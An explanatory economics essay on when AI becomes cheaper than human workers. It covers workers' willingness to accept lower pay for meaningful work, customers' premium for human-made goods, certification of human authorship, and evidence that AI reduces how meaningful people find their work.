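An employer who wants to replace a worker will look for the cheapest system that does the job well enough. The benchmark studies measure something close to that, so their higher figures are probably more relevant than an average over every model on sale. But doing well on a benchmark is easier than doing a job. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a rough estimate of a five- to tenfold decline a year, with the warning that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle. It also suggests that models below a certain size may never make good general-purpose agents, which would eventually slow the decline.

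### What agents cost on long tasks

The best models are getting more expensive to run, even as any given level of performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rises three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this expense will last. In Epoch AI's summary of his argument, recent training methods help mainly by letting models use longer outputs, which users pay for every time they run the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given task soon drops. If the fastest trends continue, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

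Both trends can hold at once, and they affect different workers. A tutor who teaches the same algebra every year competes with AI that keeps getting cheaper. An investigative reporter whose editor always wants the best available research competes with the newest models, which may stay expensive for longer.

METR (2026) compared people and agents on one long task, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then gave agents the same task and found that the budget at which people became better value was between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. In most agent runs, around 70 to 90 percent of the cost was computer time for experiments rather than for running the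 agent itself.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best agents improved on the existing record by only about 1 and 1.5 percent. People were better value at larger budgets because the agents had stopped producing useful ideas. A 5 percent pay cut would have lowered the human cost of each improvement from $2,500 to $2,375, which would probably have only slightly changed the budget at which people became better value. The Decoder also notes that METR did not test the newest models of the time or people working with AI, and today's best models are stronger still.

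### When only the keenest workers are left

The delay formula treats the discount as fixed, but the discount can grow as a field shrinks, as with the hospital's writers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally skilled illustrators. Six hundred would give up nothing to do the work, 300 would give up a tenth of their pay, 90 would give up a third, and ten would do it for free. With 1,000 posts, employers have to pay the full rate. With 400 posts, they can offer 10 percent less, and with 100, a third less. At k = 10, those discounts delay the point at which AI becomes cheaper by 17 and 64 days, respectively. With ten posts, the discount reaches 100 percent and the delay becomes infinite, because AI can't undercut someone who works for free.

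By then the job has survived only in the sense that people still do it. Nobody pays them, so it can't provide a living.

Not all unpaid work shows that people love what they do. *The Politics of Unpaid Labour* (2025) distinguishes between people who work unpaid for a "non-monetary higher value" and people who must take on extra tasks outside their job, which amounts to wage theft. Only the first group has a 100 percent meaning discount. A newspaper that expects its reporters to edit video in their own time has cut their hourly pay, whether or not they enjoy the editing.

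AI can replace even a volunteer. If she works for nothing, the condition becomes g ≤ c + p. When the AI's drawings are worth $10 more to the customer than hers and cost $1 to make, the customer will use her work only if the human premium is at least $9.

### Why the employer may not get the discount

A worker's willingness to take less pay protects her job only if her employer can pay her less. A minimum wage limits how far pay can fall, which leaves low-paid workers less room to take a cut. If the minimum is $15 an hour, the $40 writer could give up 62.5 percent of her pay before reaching it, while a care assistant who would otherwise earn $18 could give up only about 17 percent.

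Pay scales can block the discount much sooner. Suppose a school has to pay $40 an hour to every teacher with ten years' experience. A teacher who would work for $30 still costs $40, and she keeps the other $10 as economic rent. Her attachment to the job may make her less likely to quit, but it doesn't make her cheaper than software. An employer who can't tell which staff would accept less has the same problem.

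Workers also cost more than their wages. Someone has to supervise them, give them somewhere to work and run the payroll. Let w_min be the lowest wage that the law or the pay scale allows, and let s be these other costs. The condition then becomes

max(u − m, w_min) + s ≤ c + p − g

If s is $10 an hour, the $40 writer costs $50 in total, and a 5 percent discount on her wage lowers that total by only 4 percent. At k = 10, the discount then delays the point at which AI becomes cheaper by about 6.5 days instead of 8. Supervision has a far larger effect on volunteers. Without it, AI would never become cheaper than a writer who works for free. With it, she costs $10 an hour, and AI that started at $50 would reach that price in about 8 months at k = 10, or 2.3 years at k = 2.

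AI companies can respond to the discount by cutting their own prices. In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models a developer who sets the fee for using a machine according to what the human alternative would cost. Suppose the fee is $35 and the machine costs $1 to run. If workers offer to do the job for $30, the developer can charge $29 and still make $28. The workers would lose their jobs anyway, and employers would pay less for AI. The discount may also shrink, since in Gans's model a machine can take away some of the meaning of the work, and workers then need more pay.

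### Unpaid hours and a reason to automate enjoyable work

In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans (2026) argues that employers don't get a further discount from the extra unpaid hours that some people who enjoy their work put in. He compares two kinds of hourly contract. In one, the firm decides how the worker spends all her time. In the other, it sets a minimum amount of paid time for each task, and she can add unpaid time. If both contracts lead to the same work, they cost the firm the same amount.

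For example, a software engineer might accept $360 for a ten-hour day, with six hours of documentation, which bores her, and four hours building a tool, which she enjoys. The firm can require all ten hours and pay her $36 an hour. It can also require only two of the hours on the tool and pay $45 an hour for the eight required hours, knowing that she will work the other two unpaid. She accepts $360 because she enjoys the tool work, so treating the two unpaid hours as an additional saving counts her enjoyment twice.

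This can also mislead researchers who try to find the meaning discount in wage data. Suppose the same engineer could earn $40 an hour in an equally skilled but dull job. Under the second contract, payroll records show her earning $45 an hour, so the enjoyable job seems to pay 12.5 percent more, but she earns only $36 for each hour she actually works, 10 percent less than in the dull job. Gans warns more generally that two jobs with the same AI system, automated tasks and payrolls can differ in how long people work and how they spend that time.

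The second contract also gives firms a reason to automate tasks that people like, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Why salaried jobs might handle AI differently than hourly ones*. Automating a task saves wages and may also make the remaining human tasks more productive. The saving is smaller for enjoyable tasks, because people will do them for lower pay, and this favours leaving those tasks to people. But the firm can't stop the engineer from spending more time on her tool than is best for the business. Automating the task solves that problem, a motive that Gans calls containment.

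Enjoyment can therefore protect a task or put it at risk, and the model doesn't imply that firms will generally automate the least enjoyable tasks first. Containment is most plausible in research, software and creative work, where an employer can check the result but can't easily limit the time people put in. By that reasoning, it is a greater risk for an illustrator on an hourly contract than for a care assistant with fixed shifts. According to Gans, a salary that covers the whole mix of tasks removes the problem. Salaried reporters and teachers should therefore be less exposed.

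Gans's engineer has an O-ring job, in which every task is essential and poor work on one reduces the value of the rest. In such jobs, comparing an hour of human work with an hour's worth of AI work can give the wrong answer. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* that automating one task changes the return from automating the others, so firms may need to automate several together or none. Workers' incomes can rise when AI takes over part of a job, because they can concentrate on the remaining tasks. A tutor can't compete on cost with software that marks homework for pennies, but if she uses the time saved to prepare better lessons, her hours with the child may be worth more than before.

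## Will customers pay more for work done by a human?

Many people say they would pay more for work done by a person, but they often don't pay more when researchers ask them to spend real money. The best evidence of a human premium comes from things that buyers want to have to themselves, such as art prints. For everyday creative work by a stranger, the premium seems to be small or zero. Some taxi passengers have even paid extra to ride without a driver.

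A small premium would not save many jobs. The writer who would accept $27.20 an hour needs a premium of $26.20 to compete with AI that costs $1 for the same work. If customers value the AI's version at $40, they must value hers about two-thirds more.

### Four reasons to want a person

A couple might pay more for a human painter to do their wedding portrait for several reasons. They may expect a better likeness from her than from an AI system, or want a picture that nobody can reproduce. They may enjoy sitting for her, or think it wrong to give a painter's work to a machine. Better AI would weaken some of these reasons more than others.

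Expected quality is the reason for paying more that is most likely to fade. It isn't strictly part of the human premium, but a customer who wrongly believes that AI does worse work will pay extra for a human until she learns otherwise. If AI becomes better than the painter, quality will be a reason to choose AI instead.

Uniqueness may last longer as a reason to pay for human work, depending on what the couple mean by it. AI can make a different portrait for every couple at almost no cost, so variety alone won't protect the painter. If they want something scarce, she has an advantage that better AI won't remove, because she can finish only a few portraits a month.

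The relationship matters as long as the couple want this particular painter's company. If any friendly, attentive company would do, a machine may eventually provide it. Moral objections should last longest, since someone who thinks it wrong to automate a job won't change her mind just because the machine improves. But many people who object to AI in a job turn out to be worried about how well it would do the work.

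### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people design better products than AI and whether customers pay extra for a human designer. They ran three studies with 1,025 Americans, using real payments and publishing their plans in advance.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three computer games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks or a paddle and ball, and improved it by sending three rounds of ideas to an AI coding agent, which wrote the code. For the competing games, another AI model received one request to make the basic game more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote a short description for the same coding agent, but had no chance to test or improve the game.

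The same people then became customers. After trying a game, each customer gave the highest price she would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the basic version. The computer drew a random price between zero and $1, and she bought the game at that price if it was no higher than her maximum. Her best strategy was to answer truthfully, because her answer affected whether she bought the game but not the price. The designer received the customer's maximum as a bonus.

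On average, customers would pay 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games designed by people. In the second study, 180 people from the creative industries, including 51 who worked in video games, designed games. In the third, 549 new customers would still pay less for the professionals' games than for the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations, and they rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a group of outstanding human designers who could beat the AI's best games but didn't find one.

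The AI may have won partly because its instructions to the coding agent contained more ideas. They averaged 235 words per game, compared with 89 for professionals and 60 for amateurs.

Customers might still pay extra for work because a human did it, even if they like it less. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann told only some customers whether a human or an AI had designed each game. Across the studies, customers who weren't told would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and those who were told would pay 6.0 cents more. In the condition for keeping a job, the AI's lead in quality, g, was therefore worth 6.8 cents, and the human premium, p, was 0.8 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because g was larger than p, a designer who worked for free would still lose to an AI that cost nothing to run.

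The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest premium. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a 95 percent range of about −5 to +7 cents. The upper end is nearly a fifth of the average price of a human-designed game, far short of the two-thirds the writer needs.

Customers had understood the labels, since they correctly recalled the designer of 93 percent of the games. Without labels, they couldn't tell the difference, and put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for people's games. Telling some customers that their money would go to the designer didn't change what they would pay.

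Amateur designers had predicted that customers would pay 9 cents less for the AI's game than for their own, and professional designers had predicted 17 cents less. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

Most of the amateurs liked designing games. They were at least moderately proud of about 81 percent of their games, and would pay to show a similar share on a public website. After watching the AI design a game, people made games that customers found more fun, creative and polished. But the designers' pride in their games fell by 0.14 standard deviations, and the amount they would pay to show them fell by about as much. Both declines are borderline statistically significant, and people's enjoyment of the task did not clearly change.

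Unlike most paid work, the experiment involved small sums, games designed in minutes, and customers who played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann expect the results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets dominated by stars, such as music and books. The most important limit is that the customers had no relationship with the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity between a maker and a customer might create a preference that a label does not. A parent may have known a teacher for three years, for example, while these customers knew each designer only as an anonymous participant.

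### What people say and what they pay

Survey results are more encouraging. *Struggle Premium* (2026) found that 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans than for AI-generated work.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared such answers with what people would actually give up. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read the same opening, but half believed Brown had written it and half knew an AI had. They then interrupted the story and asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the end, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. As in the games experiment, a random price made it sensible to answer honestly.

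Readers who knew that AI wrote the story rated it lower, especially for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent, and the time they were willing to spend typing differed by less than 2 percent. Afterwards, 36.6 percent of participants said they would pay more for a human's story than for an AI's. Among them, those who read the AI-labelled version rated it half a standard deviation lower than those who thought it was Brown's, but offered about as much to finish it.

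These readers were already halfway through the story, and they might have been less willing to start one by an AI. They also decided in private. Abel and Johnson point out that some people may pay for human writing to show others what they value. That motive would matter more for a book on a coffee table than for a file on a phone.

Surveys overstate the premium partly because respondents don't have to pay it. Asking about AI also draws attention to who made the product, which a shopper might otherwise hardly consider next to the price. And a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much more someone would pay, so a person who would pay 1 percent more counts the same as one who would pay double.

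Some people who said they would pay more for human writing may have been expressing an opinion about how society should treat writers. Of this group, 63.9 percent gave human writers' livelihoods as a reason. Someone can want writers to earn a living and still see little point in paying extra for one story, since a single purchase barely helps.

If customers exaggerate how much more they would pay for work done by a human, and workers exaggerate how much pay they would give up for meaningful work, both errors will make a forecast based on their answers overestimate the chance that those workers' jobs survive automation.

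### Things people want to have to themselves

People will sometimes pay more for human work. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes an experiment, run with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid on physical art prints. Human-made prints gained 44 percent in value when there was only one copy instead of many, while AI-generated prints gained 21 percent. Bidders seemed to see AI art as reproducible even when few copies existed.

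Suppose either kind of print is worth $10 to a buyer when there are many copies. The only copy of a print would then be worth $14.40 if a person made it and $12.10 if an AI did. The $2.30 difference is a human premium of 19 percent. The real premium may be higher, because the example assumes that people value both kinds equally when there are many copies.

People can value exclusivity even when nobody else will know about it. In earlier experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that randomly chosen others could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone.

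This kind of premium depends on keeping copies scarce, so it won't work for a lot of useful work. A children's hospital wants every family to have its guide to surgery, and no parent values the guide more because other parents can't get it. Exclusive work may also provide a living for few people. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) warn in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* that the market for verified human work could pay well per item but sustain only a limited number of livelihoods, with wealthy people among its main customers.

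Even a little help from AI may eliminate the premium for human work. In McGurk and Khachaturov's account of the auction research, minimal AI involvement disproportionately reduced what people would pay, as though it had contaminated the work. This might explain why the games experiment found no premium, since an AI agent wrote the code for every game and the labels said that the human designers had worked with an AI. Another possible explanation is that nobody expects a minute of play to be exclusive. An experiment that sold games with and without AI-written code could help settle the question.

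The idea that buyers value human labour for its own sake is older than generative AI. In 2015, Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer described a "handmade effect", in which a handmade label made products seem more valuable by suggesting that someone had put care into them.

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021), in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, found that people prefer human labor more strongly for products that express something about their owner. They asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed, and to rate whether they would prefer a person or a supervised robot to do it if the results were identical. On a scale from 1 to 6, with 6 the strongest preference for a person, the average was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for having one removed.

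People can prefer human work even when the human never touches the product. In another study, participants imagined being doctors who wanted a printed poster of a skull, and they preferred a human's design to an algorithm's. The preference was stronger when the poster was for decorating the office than when it was for explaining anatomy to patients. In a third study, people preferred human-made frames for their glasses but didn't mind who made the lenses. A wish for uniqueness helped to explain this difference, but quality and a wish for products made with love did not.

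Nobody in these studies bought anything, and the frames and lenses cost the same whoever made them. The results therefore show which option people prefer but not how much extra they would pay for it. The explanation also depends on robots making identical goods, which fits a 2021 factory better than a system that can produce a new design for every customer. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Puntoni as expecting the preference to last, and perhaps to grow as machines do more. The print auction lends this view some support, because bidders treated AI art as reproducible even when only one copy existed.

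### Relationships and moral objections

In some services, the customer pays for a particular person's attention. McGurk and Khachaturov propose asking whether someone's judgement, attention, accountability or participation is part of what the buyer wants or only part of how the product is made. By this test, the therapist is part of what a therapy client wants, but the person who formats the clinic's leaflets is not.

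The evidence that customers pay for this attention is weaker than the argument for it. Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and then reversed course, hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that comfortable seats, ceramic cups and handwritten notes on cups had encouraged customers to stay. Of these, only the notes involve a person's attention, and Starbucks changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the baristas contributed.

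McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that people also form emotional bonds with chatbots such as Replika. They expect human relationships to hold their value better in professional care, therapy and education than in companionship, because a professional chooses to give her attention and is accountable for what she does. Accountability can protect a job even if customers would pay no premium, because the law sometimes requires a licensed person to take responsibility.

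The survey evidence on moral objections is clearer. Simon Friis and James Riley (2025) asked 2,357 American adults whether they supported automating occupations sampled from a list of 940, first with AI as it was and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the public supported automating 30 percent of occupations with existing AI and 58 percent with the better, cheaper AI. Much of the initial resistance was therefore about performance.

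In a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people rejected AI however good or cheap it was. On a scale of moral objection from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and search marketing strategists 2.31, according to Search Engine Journal. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose the use of AI in general, but most of those who did said that proof of its benefits would not change their view.

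These answers are limited evidence about which jobs will survive, because people can object to automated childcare without having children or paying for childcare. Their objection protects a childcare worker's job only if parents act on it, or if voters persuade governments to restrict the machines. Even if people keep doing the work, there may be fewer jobs. Poznań University of Economics and Business reports that 94 to 96 percent of respondents in Friis and Riley's survey accepted AI as a tool to support human work. If AI took over a therapist's notes and scheduling, she could see more patients, and a clinic might need fewer therapists without anyone objecting on moral grounds.

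### When customers pay to avoid a person

The human premium can also be negative. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis have cost more on average than rides with human drivers. The table shows average quoted fares collected by Obi, a company that compares ride prices. EVMagz reported the fares for the first period, and Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reported those for the second.

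| Service | Spring 2025 | Around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |
| Tesla | not yet in the market | $8.17 |

Waymo's fares were 31 percent higher than Uber's in the first period and 13 percent higher in the second. Sherwood News reports that the difference had nearly disappeared on longer trips. Tesla's low fares don't show how much passengers value a ride without a driver, because its cars still carried a human safety driver (Obi, 2026) and, according to Axios, the company was probably subsidising the rides. *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (Carscoops, August 2026) warns that rides with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could cost more than an Uber.

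The fare gap is only a rough measure of the human premium. Waymo's passengers may be paying for the quality of the car or a smoother ride. Obi's chief revenue officer partly credited novelty and excitement about the technology, both of which should wear off. Tips also narrow the gap, and by the end of 2025, someone who would tip an Uber driver $2 paid almost the same for either service. A small fleet also needs to attract only the passengers who like driverless cars most, just as a small charity can hire the writers who care most about its work. As its fleet grows, Waymo has to attract people who don't mind having a driver, so the extra amount it can charge should fall.

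Even so, human drivers can lose work to a machine that isn't cheaper. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports, using data from the company Gridwise, that drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo is responsible.

Embarrassment could also make the premium negative. A man with a rash may prefer to describe it to a machine, and an adult who struggles to read may prefer to practise with software rather than in front of a tutor. If they would pay more for the machine at equal quality, a human would have to charge less than the AI to attract them. But people may also choose a chatbot because it's free or available at midnight, so its popularity wouldn't prove that they want to avoid a person. The man with the rash might also prefer a machine for his first awkward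 question but a doctor for the diagnosis.

### Proving that a person did the work

Customers who would pay a premium for human work still have to know whether a person did it. McGurk and Khachaturov call human authorship a credence attribute, a feature buyers can't reliably check from the product itself. Sellers therefore have a reason to pass off cheap AI work as human.

The effect on the writer's job can be large. Suppose customers would pay a premium of $30 for an hour of writing if they were certain that a person had done it, but only a share q of the work on sale as human really is. If customers know this and care only about the average, they will pay a premium of at most

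q × $30

The writer needs a premium of $26.20, so at least 87 percent of the claims must be true. If only 60 percent are true, the premium falls to $18 and she loses the job, even though customers value her work as much as before. Honest writers then leave the market, the share of false claims rises and the premium falls further. Certification can stop this decline, but if it adds $2 to the cost of each hour, at least 94 percent of certified work must be genuine for the writer to keep her job.

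McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to verify work at first by relying on makers they know or commissioning it directly. They expect certification bodies, labelling standards and trusted brokers to take over as imitations improve and these methods become too limited. Drawing on a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, they argue that formal certification becomes likely when sellers' claims are hard to check, the market is large enough to cover the cost and buyers can coordinate.

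Software can only partly help customers verify that a human did the work. Content Credentials, which are tamper-resistant records attached to a file, can show how someone edited it and whether they used AI, but not whether the person who signed the work exercised any real judgement. Experts still dispute the reliability of AI-text detectors and watermarks, and a false accusation could cost an honest writer her income.

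Certifiers also have to decide what "human" means. Most creative work may soon involve some AI. A label that forbids AI altogether would exclude a novelist who used it to check her spelling, but buyers would learn almost nothing from one that allows any amount. McGurk and Khachaturov want labels to record who wrote the work, who reviewed it and who is responsible for it. That would be fairer to people who use AI for minor tasks. But if buyers react to any trace of AI as strongly as the print bidders seem to have, disclosing it could cost the seller most of the premium.

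Proof that a person did the work can also harm the workers it is meant to protect. An employer could use it to justify recording every keystroke, and a platform that controls the certificates could keep much of the premium. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore propose certificates that workers can take from one platform to another and that confirm a person's role without constant monitoring. Those who most need certification, including many low-paid and migrant care workers, may be least able to afford it.

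It isn't clear that labels will raise prices. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has introduced labelling guidelines in response to the surge in AI-made books. But in an article for Stuff (2025), Abel and Johnson question whether such labels can curb their spread. Cara, a portfolio site for artists, bans AI-generated submissions. McGurk and Khachaturov take this as early evidence of a separate market for human art, though not yet of a lasting price premium.

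Workers who meet their customers in person can easily show that a human is doing the work. Parents can see the childminder, and a congregation can see its priest. A tutor on a video call may find this harder to prove, and an illustrator who delivers a finished file finds it harder still. Workers who meet customers in person are therefore better able to keep a premium for human work, even if customers value the illustrator's work just as highly.

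## Does work stay meaningful once AI can do it?

A worker's meaning discount probably changes as AI improves, though the calculations so far treat it as fixed. Many people find their work meaningful partly because others depend on them for it, and AI can weaken that feeling before any employer starts using it. Pleasure in a craft is less vulnerable to AI simply existing, but it tends to fade when people hand the craft over to a machine. The meaning people get from close contact with pupils, patients and clients looks safest. The discount is therefore likely to shrink more in writing and illustration than in teaching and care.

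### Being useful and being needed

In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans models workers as valuing both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. A machine that can do the job doesn't make a worker's output less useful, but it reduces the difference she makes even if nobody ever uses it, because she knows the job could get done without her.

Suppose the writer who wants $40 an hour for dull work has a job at the children's hospital. She values its meaning at $8 an hour: $3 because the guides help families, and $5 because the families depend on her to write them. Her reservation wage is $32. An AI system could do an hour of her work equally well for $34, and parents don't care who writes the guides. With no human premium and no difference in quality, the condition for keeping her job is

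40 − 8 ≤ 34

This holds as long as she doesn't know about the AI. Once she learns that it could write the guides, she loses the $5, and the condition becomes

40 − 3 ≤ 34

Work can become less meaningful once AI can do it. A hospital writer who no longer feels needed now wants $37 an hour, so the hospital saves $3 an hour by replacing her with AI, although the AI is no better or cheaper than before. When she felt needed, she accepted a low enough wage that replacing her would not have saved money.

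The example assumes that her pay can change. If her contract fixes it at $38, her rent, the amount she earns above her reservation wage, falls from $6 to $1, so she stays and bears the whole $5 loss herself. If the contract pays $35, she can absorb only $3 of the loss before she would rather leave.

The hospital may also lose money even if it doesn't buy the AI. If the AI cost $45, the hospital would keep the writer but have to pay her $37 instead of $32 for the same work. Gans calls this kind of harm a "meaning externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

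### Why a developer might advertise the threat

A developer can profit from this loss of meaning. Suppose the AI costs the developer $34 to run for each hour of the writer's work. Before the writer knows about the AI, the hospital would pay no more than $32 for it, so the developer would lose $2 an hour. After a public demonstration, which earns nothing itself, the developer can license the AI for just under $37 an hour and make nearly $3.

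The hospital now pays nearly $5 an hour more than before, $2 more than the developer gains. The writer gains nothing, because she moves to a $40 job she likes no better than her old one. So inventing the machine was profitable but left people worse off overall.

This also affects which jobs are worth automating. Suppose a simpler job with no special meaning pays $35, compared with $32 for the hospital job. Once the machines exist, the simpler job still pays $35, but the hospital would have to pay a person $37. If both machines cost the same to develop and run, automating the hospital job is more profitable, even though its current wage is lower. Gans concludes that developers can favour the more meaningful, lower-paid task. Low pay may therefore protect a job from automation less than it seems to.

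Gans distinguishes a machine's technical quality from its salience, or how aware people are of it. Higher quality improves the product, which raises g in the condition for keeping a job. Salience by itself only makes human work less valuable to the person doing it, which lowers m. A misleading AI demonstration could therefore make writers more expensive to hire before the AI could write a usable guide.

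These examples apply only when an AI system costs about as much as a person. When AI is much cheaper, making a job less meaningful usually has little effect on when the worker loses it. If the price of AI falls tenfold a year, halving a 32 percent wage discount means she loses her job only about a month sooner.

Losing meaning matters far more when the premium customers pay barely covers the writer's wage. If the premium is $30 and AI costs $1, an employer can pay up to $31. That is enough for a writer who accepts $27.20, a 32 percent discount, because she finds the work meaningful. If the work loses half the meaning she values at $12.80, she wants $33.60 and loses the job, even though customers value her as much as before.

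### Evidence that people feel less needed

The closest test of this mechanism is an experiment described by Brookings, an American research institute. People in the United States and the Netherlands judged the same public health slogans, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had written them and others that a human professional had. Those told that AI had written the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful and were 13 percent less likely to offer one of their own. About 26 percent of participants offered one, so the difference is only 3 or 4 percentage points. The researchers didn't ask anyone to name a wage, so the experiment can't show how much more pay people would want.

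How much an AI does on its own initiative may matter as well as how competent it is. *The New Social Image* (2026) asked people what their jobs would be like alongside AI systems that varied in both. People expected their work to have the least impact when the AI was both highly competent and highly proactive, with an average rating of 2.90, compared with 3.45 to 3.71 for the other three combinations. They expected a colleague's work to lose even more of its impact. This was a small study of expectations, but it suggests that a capable AI that waits for instructions may do less harm than one that takes the lead.

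AI can also make extra effort less worthwhile. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, by Chen, Gong and colleagues, reports an experiment with professional illustrators. AI helped them improve their work quickly at first, but sharply reduced what they gained from sustained effort. An illustrator who used to be proud of what a third day of work added to a picture may find that it adds very little now.

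### What people lose when they use AI

People can enjoy a task without being needed for it. They still knit for pleasure, centuries after machines began doing it faster. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, designers took less pride in their games after watching the AI, but didn't clearly enjoy the task less.

Working with AI seems to reduce enjoyment more than just knowing about AI does. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compares AI-assisted creative work with work that people did alone. Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, averaged 4.08 with AI and 4.93 without it. Extrinsic motivation, which comes from rewards such as pay, fell less than half as much. The researchers suggest that intrinsic motivation depends more on the process of creating, and that AI changes this process more than it changes the finished product. If so, AI weakens the motive that leads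 people to accept lower pay.

People who keep control of the decisions may still find their work less meaningful when they use AI. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people who did an analytical task with AI felt about as free to make decisions as those who did it without, but they felt less ownership of the result under every AI arrangement the researchers tried. Students interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) described something similar in their programming courses. One said, "I definitely feel less accomplished after I use AI", because they hadn't done the work alone. Others felt less affected, and some gained confidence from seeing what AI got wrong.

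Whether work stays meaningful depends partly on how people use AI. Penn State reports a study in which about 270 professionals did writing tasks similar to their normal work. Copying and pasting the AI's answers made people doubt their skills and find the work less meaningful. Active collaboration reduced the harm, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that a passive role in the early stages of creative work can lower satisfaction and quality, and that the best writers may suffer most. An employer that wants its writers to keep accepting lower pay in exchange for meaningful work should therefore let them start the work themselves, even when having them edit an AI's draft would be quicker.

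Some of the effect may carry over to work that people do without AI. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, reports four experiments with 3,562 people. Some participants used ChatGPT for their first task and then did a second one alone, while others did both alone (Fortune, 2025). The tasks included writing a performance review for a subordinate. People who had used ChatGPT did better on the first task but not on the second. When they went back to working alone, they felt more in control but less motivated and more bored.

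People who use AI may also lose some persistence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment in which 168 people solved comprehension problems, about half of them with AI help at first. After losing the AI, that group skipped more of the remaining problems and solved 76 percent of them, compared with 89 percent for the others. This matters for meaning because people also value using and developing their skills. But both studies measured people soon after they had used AI, so neither shows what happens to someone who works with it for years.

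### Can people find the same meaning elsewhere?

Philosophers disagree about how much of this meaning people can replace. Part of the debate is about what John Danaher and Sven Nyholm called "achievement gaps" in 2021. Scripter (2026) explains in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that they argued automation can leave people without a crucial role in producing anything valuable, and so without the achievement. Their gap arises when a machine takes over the task, whereas Gans's worker loses something as soon as a machine is able to do it. Knell and Rüther later added "striving gaps", because automation can also take away the value of the effort itself.

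Critics reply that technology can make new achievements possible. With AI, a reporter may be able to find the story in a million leaked documents that she could never have read herself, and she can reasonably be proud of it. She has less to be proud of if the AI also chooses the story, checks the facts and writes the article. Whether she loses the achievement therefore depends on how much of the work she did.

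Danaher warns in *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless* that technology is more likely to empty jobs of meaning than to abolish them. But he has also argued that paid work does people considerable harm, and that losing it could be a benefit. In passages Scripter quotes, he writes that people can find excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary work, and would do so more often if they didn't have to earn a living. Mark Coeckelbergh makes a similar point: if jobs were the only thing of value, we should smoke more, since illness creates work.

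Scripter agrees that life offers other sources of meaning but denies that they make up for the loss of work. What people find meaningful depends on their own history and on the society they live in. A woman who has spent thirty years becoming a good editor can't just replace that with singing in a choir, even if singing is in some sense the better activity. Scripter is most concerned about a transitional period in which many people have lost their jobs but most of those around them still work.

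The two views suggest different futures for the meaning discount. If Danaher is right, people who can get the same satisfaction from a hobby have less reason to accept lower pay to get it at work. If Scripter is right, experienced editors and illustrators may accept large pay cuts to keep doing their work, but young people who have not yet become attached to it won't. A profession could then keep its older members for years while struggling to recruit anyone new, and its low wages would make it seem that more people wanted to join than actually did.

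### Is AI taking the dull tasks or the enjoyable ones?

AI could also make jobs more meaningful by taking over their worst parts. Suppose the hospital writer wants $40 an hour for work that means nothing to her, such as filling in forms, but would accept $10 an hour less to write guides. If she spends six hours of a ten-hour day on guides and four on forms, the meaning is worth $6 an hour on average, so she will work for $34 an hour. If AI takes over the forms and she writes guides all day, she will work for $30. If AI writes the guides and leaves her with the forms, she will want $40. The hospital may need fewer writers in either case.

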